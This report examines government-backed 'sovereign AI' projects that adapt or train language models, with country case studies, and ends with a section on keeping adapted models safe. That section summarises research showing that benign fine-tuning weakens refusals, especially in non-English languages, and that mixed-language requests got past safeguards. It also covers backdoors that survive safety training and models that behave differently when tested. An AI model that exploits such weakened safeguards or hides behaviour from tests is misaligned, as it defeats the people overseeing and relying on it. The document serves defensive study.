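The count of 67 comes from the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The index lists projects that a government announced or started after November 2022 and that meet three conditions. The government has to contribute something material, such as money or chips, under a documented agreement. The project has to treat AI as a national asset. Where the budget is public, the government has to put in at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset.

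These rules leave out governments that only buy API access, even if the supplier fine-tunes the model for them. They also leave out companies and volunteers without state backing, so a network like Masakhane would not count. The index therefore records what governments pay for, which is only part of what a country's engineers do.

By June 2026 the index had 184 projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the web page that presents the data, classifies 59% of them as infrastructure, 32% as models and 9% as datasets. Countries that build data centres to avoid relying on foreign APIs usually still use foreign chips, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one.

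Only 25 model projects name the existing model they started from. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of them, followed by Mistral, Google's models and Alibaba's Qwen. Projects that use several base models count under each. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), written by a co-author of the index, also reports Llama in 14 projects, using data from January, so no new project seems to have chosen Llama in the first half of 2026.

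Qwen has spread since 2025. Chavez counted one new Qwen-based project in each quarter of that year, and by mid-2026 CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) listed Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates as users. Chavez also lists one Qwen project under 2023, Singapore's SEA-LION, but the project began that year and its developers announced their Qwen version in November 2025.

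CNAS lists 21 of about 63 model projects (33%) as training from scratch on its web page, but in its August summary it puts the share at "about 40 percent" and calls that a new high. The most likely reason for the difference is that some projects both train from scratch and adapt existing models. In January, 17 of the 50 projects only trained from scratch, 19 only adapted an existing model, 4 did both and 10 did not disclose their approach. The from-scratch share was therefore 34% without the mixed projects and 42% with them. If the web page's 21 leaves out the same four, adding them gives 25 of about 63, or 40%.

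CNAS does not publish the calculation, so this is a guess, but it fits the figures for both dates. If it is right, the share barely changed in the first half of 2026. The number of projects did grow, and according to the web page it has more than doubled since the end of 2024.

About two-thirds of the models in the index that were trained from scratch are small, with fewer than 70 billion weights, and all of them are far behind the leading models. Some are still useful. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

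Chavez found that 43 of the 50 national model projects had released their weights or promised to, so a few recipient countries are becoming suppliers themselves.

### What the download counts measure

Hugging Face's data cover the companies, universities and hobbyists that the index leaves out. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) cleaned five years of the site's download logs by counting each user at most once a day and dropping models with fewer than 200 downloads. They also produced a version that counts only downloads in a model's first year, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. The table shows their results for models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

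| Where the model's publisher is based | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| China | 17.1% |
| United States | 15.8% |
| Britain | 3.6% |
| India | 3.4% |
| France | 1.0% |
| Germany | 0.4% |
| Singapore | 0.2% |
| Switzerland | 0.2% |
| All other countries together | under 1% |
| International or online groups | 23.8% |
| Individuals with no organisation | 33.8% |

South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which both train large models, are in the "all other countries" row. The researchers did not record where individuals live, to protect their privacy, so an engineer in Kampala who publishes under their own name counts towards the last row and not towards Uganda.

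In another ranking from the same project, which The Decoder reproduces, China has 44.2% of downloads in 2025 and the US has 27.9%. The two rankings probably differ because they credit downloads of adapted models differently. Longpre and colleagues can credit either the person who adapted the model or the developer of the base model, and crediting the base model's developer moves many downloads to China and the US. No other country reaches 4% in either ranking.

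These figures show where models come from. Hugging Face does not seem to publish download counts by the downloader's country. Hugging Face (2026) reports only that models are typically used most in the region where they were made, which suggests that local models find local users.

Figures on fine-tuning also show whose models people adapt, but not where those people live. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, Chinese base models accounted for 10% of new adapted models in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. The EU's share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama, according to Constellation Research. Many derived models are also just compressed copies that took little skill to make.

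Llama still leads in the CNAS index, which indicates that governments are slower to change models than other developers. Many national projects chose their base model in 2023 or 2024, when Llama was the obvious choice, and Qwen's Chinese origin may deter some governments.

Download totals are a poor measure of use. A health ministry that downloads a model once and serves 5,000 nurses with it adds one download, while a student whose script fetches the same model every morning adds 365 a year. Companies also count generously. Alibaba said its models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026), three times the all-time total for Qwen that UC Today reported in February. The two counts probably don't measure the same thing.

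The histories of particular teams are better evidence of what people learned, because they show what a team did after its first model.

### Singapore: one team, four suppliers

AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, began SEA-LION in 2023 to serve the languages of Southeast Asia. *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025) describes it as one of two models in a S$70 million national programme. The team trained its first models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, from scratch. Since 2024 its main releases have all started from other developers' weights.

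| Version | Base model | Developer of the base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | None | |
| 3 (2024–25) | Llama and Gemma 2 | Meta, Google |
| 4 (2025) | Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 | Google, Alibaba |
| 4.5 (2026) | Qwen 3.6 | Alibaba |
| 4.8 (September 2026) | Nemotron 3 | Nvidia |

*SEA-LION* (2025) reports that the third version covered 11 languages, including Khmer, Lao, Burmese, English and Chinese. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that for the fourth version, the team continued pretraining Gemma 3 on about 500 billion tokens and Qwen 3 on about 100 billion.

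The Qwen run, on 32 billion weights, would take about 13,000 H100 chip-hours and cost $52,000 at November 2026 prices, by the method used earlier for the health ministry. The Gemma run, on 27 billion weights, would cost about $220,000. Alibaba had already trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, so Singapore's version added less than 0.3% to the model's training data.

AI Singapore seems to pick whatever base model suits the next version and to keep several suppliers. TechNode (2025) reported the Qwen version as a move away from Meta, and other outlets treated it as a win for China. But the same generation included a version based on Google's Gemma, and within a year the team had released one based on an American model from Nvidia.

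AI Singapore has repeatedly switched between families of models, which is useful evidence about the lock-in that Xu and colleagues describe. Much of its work must have carried over each time, presumably its collection of regional text, its training methods and its tests. But AI Singapore is one well-funded team, and a ministry with two engineers might find the same switch much harder.

How much a model gains from regional training depends heavily on the base model. In *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore adapted two sizes of Nemotron 3 and scored them on SEA-HELM, its own set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. The model with 30 billion weights improved from 46.06 to 51.57, while the one with 120 billion improved from 49.30 to 63.44. A country that can only afford to adapt small models may therefore gain less from the same regional data.

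It is less clear how much of the Qwen version AI Singapore made itself. TechNode reports that Alibaba Cloud provided technical support for the training, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and evaluated the model. AI Singapore appears to have done more of the work on the Nemotron version, since *SEA-LION-v4.8* describes the model's developers doing both the continued pretraining and the later fine-tuning.

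The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat built the first versions of their Sahabat-AI models on Singapore's SEA-LION, which was built on Google's and Meta's weights. The companies therefore relied on Singapore as well as the US, but they started with a model that already handled Indonesian better than the original US models did.

### India: adapting and building by turns

Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, has alternated between adapting open-weight models and training its own. In December 2023 it released OpenHathi, a version of Llama 2 with better Hindi. In October 2024 it trained its own small model, with 2 billion weights, for ten Indian languages. The government chose Sarvam in April 2025 to build India's first sovereign language model and gave it access to 4,096 H100 chips. Renting that many would cost about $12 million a month at the November 2026 median price.

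A month later Sarvam released another adapted model, Sarvam-M, based on Mistral Small. Sarvam reported an average improvement of about 20% over Mistral Small on Indian-language tests. Few people downloaded it in its first days, and critics asked why India's national champion was fine-tuning a French model. In February 2026, at a summit in Delhi, the company presented two models it had trained from scratch, with 30 and 105 billion weights.

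Of the six countries here, India has perhaps the best example of a team that adapted existing models before building its own, but the founders of that company, Sarvam, knew a good deal about training models before they used Llama. They had worked with AI4Bharat, a laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that had been building datasets and translation models for Indian languages for years. Sarvam's first from-scratch model also came before Sarvam-M, its adaptation of a Mistral model, so the company can't have learned pretraining from that adaptation. It could use Mistral's model to practise the later stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems, and a team that trains its own model needs that skill too.

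The Indian case also shows that building a model does not end dependence on foreign chips. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, reports that American firms supplied all 38,000 processors in the government's computing facility. Joshi also describes the use of Sarvam's models in schools and in health services, where rural patients get medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp. There are no figures for how many patients do this or how good the advice is.

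India now has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country, so its government evidently thinks building models is worthwhile. But in *As AI giants duel, the Global South builds its own brainpower* (Biyela, Rageh and Rather, 2025), Tapas Kumar Mishra of the National Institute of Technology in Rourkela points out that even Hindi datasets are tiny beside English ones, and doubts that models trained from scratch can match those based on English.

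### The United Arab Emirates: builders who borrowed

The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained the Emirates' first well-known model, Falcon, from scratch and released it in 2023. (Joshi wrongly credits Falcon to G42, an Emirati AI company.) The largest of the early versions had 180 billion weights and was trained on up to 4,096 A100 chips. Because Falcon was not adapted from an existing model, there is no gain over a base model to report, and the team could not have learned from adapting one. The institute hired experienced researchers from abroad and paid for the chips.

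In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on the 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. K2 Think is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Chavez notes that the release came only months after the Emirates announced Stargate UAE, a huge data-centre project with American partners.

The university reported that K2 Think performed nearly as well as much larger models in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some of the test problems had been in the training data and that the comparisons with other models were unfair. It is therefore uncertain how much K2 Think improves on its base model.

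A team with enough money and chips can build on a foreign model without coming to depend on it, as the K2 Think team did. Researchers at the same university had already helped train a model with 65 billion weights from scratch in 2024. In December 2025 they released another, with 70 billion weights, which replaced Qwen in the second version of K2 Think. Starting with the Chinese model appears to have let the team work on reasoning while its own base model was still in training.

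Joshi cites an estimate that the Emirates have invested $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, which is more than most governments could afford.

### South Korea and the meaning of "from scratch"

South Korea's government decided that adapting foreign models was not enough. In 2025 it chose LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage to compete in building national models from scratch. According to CNAS, SK Telecom's entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion weights and uses 33 billion of them for each token. The company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips, later raised to 1,536, and the main run took about 73 days. Those 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours would cost $7 million to $10.5 million even at the lower rental price of an H100.

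Two of the five had adapted foreign models before. Upstage became known in 2023 for SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion weights. It made SOLAR by duplicating some of the layers of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights and training the result further. By the end of 2025, Upstage had trained a model of about 100 billion weights from scratch. SK Telecom adapted Qwen 2.5 for a model it released in July 2025, while also training smaller models of its own.

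In January 2026 a dispute arose in the contest over what "from scratch" means. The head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage of deriving its new model from GLM, a Chinese open-weight model family. Upstage showed its training records in public, and the accuser apologised. Naver acknowledged that the part of its model that processes images came from Alibaba's Qwen. In its first review, announced that month, the ministry dropped Naver for failing the independence test and NC AI for its lower score.

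Naver had been training large Korean language models since 2021, so lack of skill was hardly the reason it borrowed the image encoder. Good encoders are free, and building another takes time that a team could spend on its Korean text. Most engineers would call borrowing one sensible, but a government that funds a model partly to give developers practice, or because it fears losing access to foreign models, has a reason to ask them to build parts they could have downloaded.

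The dispute also affects the international counts. Under the CNAS rules, a project counts as "trained from scratch" if it trains new base weights, and the rules do not mention borrowed encoders or other components. Some models with that label may therefore contain foreign parts that nobody has looked for, whereas in Korea competitors and outside engineers had a strong motive to look.

### Uganda and Kazakhstan: adapting with few resources

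Uganda is by far the poorest of the six countries. Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, started with speech and translation, fine-tuning open models from Meta and OpenAI on data it collected in Ugandan languages. In October 2025 it released Sunflower, a pair of models based on Qwen 3 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They cover about thirty of the country's languages, and Sunbird reported that they outperformed leading models at comprehension in most of them.

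Sunbird has not trained a large model from scratch and seems to have little reason to. Many of these languages have little written text, so a model trained only on that text would have almost no knowledge beyond the languages themselves. Sunbird instead moved from translating single sentences to adapting a general model, and it can reuse its data with future base models. There seems to be no public record of how much computing power Sunflower required or how many people use the models.

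In December 2024, a research institute at Kazakhstan's Nazarbayev University released KazLLM, which it had adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1. A different group developed AlemLLM, the national model that followed in 2025. According to CNAS, that group had direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI and reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese model.

A proprietary base removes much of the appeal of open weights. Kazakh engineers cannot look up what the original model was, compare AlemLLM with it, or move to a newer version without 01.AI's help. 01.AI stopped training its own very large models in early 2025, so it is unclear where a successor would come from.

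How much Kazakhstan learned depends on the kind of support it got. If 01.AI's engineers trained the model and handed it over, Kazakhstan is in the position of the Chinese steel plants that got Soviet furnaces but no Soviet teachers. If they worked beside local staff for months, it may be closer to the plants that got both. Published sources don't seem to show which happened. Nobody has independently measured how much AlemLLM improves on its base model either, and nobody can while the base model is secret.

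### Did adapting lead to building?

The teams followed quite different paths.

| Team | What it did, in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam (India) | Adapted Llama 2, trained a small model, adapted Mistral, trained larger models | Moved to its own training |
| Upstage (South Korea) | Expanded and retrained a Mistral model, later trained its own | Moved to its own training |
| SK Telecom (South Korea) | Trained small models and adapted Qwen, then trained a very large one | Did both, then built |
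| K2 Think's university team (UAE) | Trained its own, adapted Qwen, trained its own again | Borrowed for a time |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Trained its own from the start | Never needed a base |
| AI Singapore | Trained small models, then adapted those of four suppliers | Changed suppliers |
| Sunbird AI (Uganda) | Adapted translation and speech models, then Qwen 3 | Still adapts |
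| Kazakhstan's two teams | One adapted Llama, the other worked with 01.AI | Country changed supplier |

Only Sarvam and Upstage started by adapting someone else's model and went on to train their own. They show that adapting a foreign model doesn't have to leave a team dependent on it, but they are weak evidence that adapting taught them to build, because both had experts from the beginning. Upstage's founder, Sung Kim, had run Naver's AI research before starting the company. Experts short of money would adapt a free model first and train their own when someone paid for the chips, even if they learned nothing in between.

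The two abilities also overlap only partly. Both need clean text, good tests and the later stages of training, but a team that fine-tunes a model on one machine doesn't learn how to keep more than a thousand chips working together for weeks. A team can learn some of that from continued pretraining on the scale of SEA-LION's, which may be one reason to fund it even where a smaller run would be enough.

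Singapore moved in the opposite direction, from building models to adapting them, and this does not seem like a failure. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) argues that national models trained from scratch quickly fall behind and waste public money, and that countries need "the capacity to build models". It cites Singapore's SEA-LION as a precedent. In the foreword, Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, defends Ukraine's choice of Google's Gemma by arguing that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer".

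The institute is right about cost, but it overlooks that a team that has not trained a base model for years may lose the ability, as Cohen and Levinthal's account of lockout would predict. AI Singapore's early models had at most 7 billion weights, and three years of adaptation have not shown whether it could now train one with 100 billion. A country that wants to keep that option might pay for a small training run every year or two as practice.

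The number of models a country has trained from scratch is a poor guide to what its engineers can do, because such models vary enormously in the computing they need. Lelapa AI, a company in Johannesburg, released InkubaLM in 2024 for five African languages. It has 0.4 billion weights, and the team trained it from scratch on about 2.4 billion tokens. By the same method as before, one pass through that text takes about four hours on a single H100 and costs $16. A.X K1, also trained from scratch, needed over 300,000 times as much computing.

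InkubaLM's developers released their training data along with the weights. Other African teams have adapted foreign models. Biyela and colleagues describe how the Kenyan organisation Jacaranda Health uses UlizaLlama, an adapted Llama model with 7 billion parameters, to support pregnant women and new mothers in several African languages.

### Were these countries already rich or skilled?

A simpler explanation for the pattern is that rich countries build models and poorer ones adapt them. Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates are rich, and India has a very large pool of engineers. According to CNAS, the ten biggest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment in sovereign AI, and the Emirates and Japan alone account for almost two-thirds.

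CNAS lists ten newcomers to the index in the first half of 2026, including Cambodia, Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea. It describes all ten as lower- or middle-income economies, although the World Bank classifies one of them, Uruguay, as high-income. Infrastructure accounted for 80% of that period's new projects, and 40% of all the countries in the index have only one project. It is too early to tell what the newcomers' engineers will learn.

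Money explains much, but not all, of why developers outside the US and China adapt open-weight models instead of training their own. Singapore could easily have afforded to keep training its own models but chose to adapt existing ones. Upstage was a start-up in South Korea, which had several much larger AI companies, and its SOLAR model, built on Mistral's weights, won it attention and customers at low cost. Open weights may have helped Upstage survive until the government offered to pay for a larger project. If so, they contributed to local capacity even if nobody at Upstage learned pretraining by building SOLAR.

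To isolate the effect of how a team starts, researchers would need to compare teams with similar money and skills that started differently. The United Arab Emirates comes closest, with one team that trained its own models from the start and another that first adapted other developers' models. Both ended up training large models. This suggests that a rich country with experienced researchers doesn't need the adaptation stage, but leaves open whether a poorer one would benefit from it.

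### The projects that left no record

The histories above also overrepresent successes, because teams that give up rarely publish anything about it. The CNAS index labels projects as announced, in procurement, in development or operational, but has no label for abandoned ones. CNAS updates the index when a government cancels a project, but a model that quietly stops getting new versions can stay "operational" for years. The index also leaves out projects with poor documentation and may miss those without English-language sources, which are probably more common in countries with small budgets.

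Hugging Face's records have the same bias. Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected the data, so teams that had deleted their work are missing. They then excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than a million of the 1.88 million on the site. That made sense for measuring popularity, since the remaining models accounted for 97.6% of downloads. But the excluded models might be more interesting for studying what people learned, because they must include thousands of first attempts by people who later did better work or stopped.

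There are good reasons to expect many teams that adapt open-weight models to stop. Pratik Desai, whose company KissanAI makes tools for Indian farmers, told Biyela and colleagues that the return on investment in regional language models is low because the people with money to spend still work in English. Mekki Habib, a robotics professor in Cairo, pointed to unreliable funding and a shortage of specialists. If most teams that adapt a model close within two years, the histories of those that survive make adapting look like a better way to build skill than it is.

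Biyela and colleagues named more than a dozen models from Africa, India and the Gulf in May 2025. A researcher could fairly easily go through that list and record which teams have since released a successor, changed their base model, started training their own, or published nothing more. Interviews with the last group would probably be most useful, because their engineers may have taken what they learned to a bank or a ministry, in which case the country gained some capacity even though the project failed.

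## Keeping an adapted model safe

When a team in Kampala or Jakarta trains an open-weight model to be much better at a local language, the same training run can weaken the model's safeguards without the team noticing. The team may also inherit faults from the original developer. Some repairs take only a few extra minutes of computing, but checking whether they worked requires people who know the language.

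### Why refusals wear off

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, by showing it good refusals and rewarding it for them. This changes the same weights that hold its grammar and medical knowledge, so a later team has no separate safety component to leave alone. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make the answers in the new dataset more likely, without rewarding the model for continuing to refuse. Adapter training has the same problem, because the numbers it adds alter what the model computes.

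In 2023, Qi and co-authors gave the first well-known demonstration that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that ordinary harmless data could weaken it too. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, ten harmful examples were enough, at a cost of less than $0.20. The result held for Meta's Llama 2 and for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through an API, so keeping the weights secret does not remove the weakness.

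*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews later work on fine-tuning with harmless data. Llama 2 lost some of its safeguards after training on school maths problems, and training meant to improve reasoning could do more damage. In one study, examples with lists, bullet points or formulas tended to do the most harm. This could affect a health ministry that trains a model on treatment guidelines, which are full of lists.

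The damage doesn't come simply from disturbing the weights. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) tested Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights from the Canadian company Cohere. It found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions increased unsafe answers in Korean by 14 percentage points, while equally large random changes to the weights caused no increase. One plausible explanation is that the training data showed the model answering every request, so it learned to answer more of them.

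### Damage that an English test can miss

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 357 models. They started with six small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, separately in nine languages, including English, Hindi, Tagalog and Irish. Then they counted how often each model complied with 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language it was fine-tuned in.

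The Gemma model with 1 billion weights complied with 30% of the English requests before fine-tuning, 66% after training on harmless English data, and 77% after training on harmless Hindi data. Hawkins and colleagues had chosen strong training settings, but the model trained on Hindi data still complied with 45% when they used gentler ones.

The larger Gemma model's results are a better warning for a national project. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English, most of the versions fine-tuned in other languages complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, so a team in Maputo that tested only in English could have concluded that its model had become safer.

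Other models behaved differently. The smallest Qwen model refused more after fine-tuning, probably because it was getting worse at everything, since it also complied with fewer harmless requests. Neither a short test of general knowledge nor the amount of change inside the model gave consistent warning of safety changes. In five of the six models, English training changed the internal patterns linked to harmful requests the most, but it often changed compliance the least.

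Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya much as a small company might, using 1,800 harmless instructions split equally among English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave it 291 harmful requests in each language. A guard model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers before fine-tuning and 17.9% after. The share flagged rose by 4.4 percentage points in Chinese and did not change detectably in English.

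Leaving Korean out of the training data made no detectable difference to the Korean result. The flagged share also rose in three other languages the team had not trained on, by about 12 percentage points in Thai, 9 in Javanese and 8 in Vietnamese. A ministry therefore has to test every language people will use with its service, including those it did not adapt the model for.

The guard model overstated the damage, though. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read a sample of answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. Each found a rise of 6 to 10 points, compared with 14 by the guard's measure. One of the researchers also read Korean answers blind and found no rise. Part of the gap may come from style, because the guard also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless questions. On a second model, from IBM, the guard's measure showed an even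 larger rise, but only two of four readers found one.

Neither study fine-tuned a model in an African language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of earlier research, predicts similar problems in those languages, because training on harmless data in new languages, even invented ones, has weakened safeguards in other experiments. Both studies also used much less training than a project like SEA-LION, so we can't tell from them how much safety such a project loses. National projects could easily test this by giving their model and its base model the same harmful requests in each language, then publish the results.

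### Restoring the safeguards

If the base model already handles the language well, a ministry can avoid some of this damage by supplying local treatment guidelines with each question instead of fine-tuning. For neglected languages, though, fine-tuning may be the only way to get usable answers, and the team then has to repair the damage.

The repair that needs the fewest resources is to mix examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. Nikkumbh and colleagues collected 47 refusals that Tiny Aya had given before fine-tuning and added one or five copies of each to the harmless instructions. They compared this with SafeGrad, a method that checks each training step against a set of refusals and reduces the part of the step that would weaken them. The table gives the range over three training runs.

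| Version of Tiny Aya | Korean answers to harmful requests that the guard flagged | Harmless English requests that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuned without a repair | 15.5–19.2% | 6.0–7.2% |
| Fine-tuned with SafeGrad | 8.2–10.7% | 7.6–10.8% |
| Refusals mixed in once | 8.2–9.3% | 14.0–15.2% |
| Refusals mixed in five times | 6.2–8.9% | 13.2–15.2% |

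Five copies brought the Korean figure nearly back to where it started, but the model then refused about one in seven harmless English requests. These requests were written to look dangerous, so most users would meet fewer refusals. Nurses are an exception, because they ask about overdoses and poisons every day. A model that refuses to tell a nurse the maximum dose of paracetamol for a child could cause harm.

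Each of these training runs took 75 to 90 minutes on an Apple laptop, so computing power is no obstacle. Getting good examples of refusals is harder. If the base model rarely refuses in Luganda, local speakers will have to write the examples, which might take a few days.

The measured benefit may also be too high. The harmful requests used for the 47 refusals came from the same collection as the test requests, although the team kept the two sets separate. Nobody has read the repaired models' answers, and the guard may rate them as safe simply because they are worded as explicit refusals.

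A team can also repeat safety training after adapting a model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters and its partners, including Imperial College London, adapted the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. They first changed its political values, then trained it on legal and other professional text, and finally taught it to prefer better answers over worse ones, including on safety. The original model scored 95.9 on a test with adversarial requests. Its score fell to 78.8 after the change of values and recovered to 93.4 in the finished model.

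The final stage had many other aims, so the safety examples may explain only part of the recovery. A separate robustness score fell from 66.7 to 42.2 and recovered only to 60.3. The developers had also checked the change of values with another safety test, and there the refusal rate fell by 0.8 points. That test ran with the model's reasoning switched off, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a team that relied on it alone would have missed most of the damage.

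Thomson Reuters assigned up to three dozen engineers and scientists to the project and used up to 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The company puts the total cost at about $40 million, although the final training run cost less than $450,000. A ministry can use the same method on a small model for far less, partly because Nvidia publishes safety data that the project also used. The ministry still needs someone who understands this kind of training, and local experts who can say which of two answers is better.

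### Checking what goes in and out

Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change a guard model, which also needs little extra hardware. Qwen3Guard has 4 billion weights and takes 8 GB of memory at 16 bits, so it fits beside the health ministry's model on one H100. The ministry can use it without training data, but has to decide which answers to block. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accepts a written policy, so a lawyer and a doctor could adapt it to local rules without programming.

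Guard models are less dependable outside the main languages. Nikkumbh and colleagues compared several models' verdicts with their own on 30 answers per language. Qwen3Guard agreed with them on at least 24 of the 30 in English, Chinese and Korean, but on fewer than 24 in Swahili. OpenAI's guard model agreed on 26 in English and 22 in Korean, even though it was given the team's labelling rule as its policy. With only 30 answers, a difference of two or three could be chance, so a ministry should repeat the check with a few hundred answers of its own.

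Singapore has its own guard models. GovTech, the government's technology agency, developed LionGuard 2 for the English, Chinese, Malay and, in part, Tamil used there, and AI Singapore made the SEA-Guard family for Southeast Asia. The version of LionGuard 2 that GovTech described in 2025 used an OpenAI model to turn text into numbers before classifying it, so even a local safeguard can depend on a foreign supplier. A country that checks a Qwen model with Qwen3Guard relies on Alibaba for both, and the guard may miss the same things the model does.

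Simple filters and human monitoring take almost no computing power. The health ministry could send every question about a child's dose to a table that pharmacists have approved, and have a clinician read a sample of conversations each week. This requires staff time, and rules to protect patients whose details appear in the logs. Word filters also miss unusual spellings and mixed languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites a study in which mixed-language requests got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. Those are old models, but many Africans mix languages in ordinary conversation, so tests should include mixed-language questions.

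Limiting the service to registered nurses makes deliberate misuse less likely and easier to trace. It needs only an ordinary login system, but it doesn't prevent dangerous answers to honest questions. There seem to be no published measurements of how much filtering, monitoring or access limits reduce harm in services like this one. The ministry could start by counting the dangerous answers its clinicians find each month before and after a change.

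None of these measures controls what people do with their own copies of the base model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, notes that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed. A government that makes its own service safer still can't keep those versions out of the country.

### Faults that come with the base model

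Chinese rules give developers a reason to build political limits into their models. Under an official standard from 2024, companies that offer AI to the public in China should test it with sensitive questions, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. If a developer in Tokyo adapts such a model, the new version may still refuse some of those questions.

Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, measured how much of this survives. They asked 25 open-weight models 300 questions in Chinese, drawn from a Chinese test set, about the Communist Party, national security, Taiwan and similar subjects. The 17 Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of the questions. Four Japanese models that companies had adapted from Qwen did so on 11.7%, and four of Meta's Llama models on 5.8%.

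The Japanese models varied widely around their average. One refused or hedged on 35.7% of the questions, nearly as many as the Chinese models. Another did so on 11%, and the other two on almost none. One of them also answered that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China". All four had continued pretraining on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why this removed the Chinese influence from some and not from others. They also found that some Japanese models built on Chinese ones were officially registered as "domestic base models".

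The study searched for phrases such as "I cannot answer", which misses slanted answers that contain no refusal. Many of the questions also ask for help with disinformation, which a model might refuse for ordinary safety reasons. One old Llama model refused or hedged on 21.3% of the questions.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates the two kinds of refusal better. It compares how often a model helps with harmless political claims with how often it helps with criticism of China that appears in mainstream Western reporting. For ten of the 19 models, the two rates differed by less than 10 points. But censorship explained part of the low compliance of models from two Chinese developers, and an ordinary safety score could have counted those refusals as caution.

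Retraining can reduce a known slant considerably. On a test of political neutrality, Thomson Reuters' model went from 51.5 to 97.3 out of 100. The Japanese company Sakana AI adapted Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and reports a rise from 34.1% to 56.3% on its own test. The two companies' scores aren't comparable because the tests are different, but Sakana's model still failed often.

A developer's nationality is a poor guide to how much retraining its model needs. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 33.5 and 31.3 for neutrality, but GLM-5.2, also Chinese, scored 91.0, higher than the American models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. But other AI models graded the answers, so the scores partly reflect what those models rate as neutral.

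Open weights also let outsiders look for slant inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified internal features of Qwen3-8B that correspond to particular pro-government narratives. When the researchers strengthened these features and asked "What's on your mind?", the model produced such narratives without being asked about them. Weakening the features had no clear effect, so finding a slant this way doesn't necessarily make it possible to remove it.

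Faults that nobody thinks to look for are harder to deal with. Lin and colleagues are particularly concerned about backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the model receives a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Testers who don't know the trigger will probably never use it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic planted backdoors in their own models and found that standard safety training could fail to remove them. Running the model on a machine without an internet connection stops it from sending data abroad, but a backdoor could still change its answers.

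Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a fault without a trigger might not show up in a test. If a team can't accept that risk, its surest option is a fully open model, because the team can inspect the training data and retrain the model without any suspect data it finds. Such models are usually weaker, so the choice should depend on what the system does.

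No leading developer seems to have been caught hiding a backdoor in an open-weight model. A backdoor would do limited damage in a service that only answers nurses' questions, but it could do far more in a system that writes software for a power grid. In a system like that, a government should also restrict what the model can change and have people or another developer's model check its work.

### Who does the safety work

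Open weights give a country more control over safety than an API does, as their defenders argue. A ministry can change what its model refuses and keep using a version it has tested for as long as it likes.

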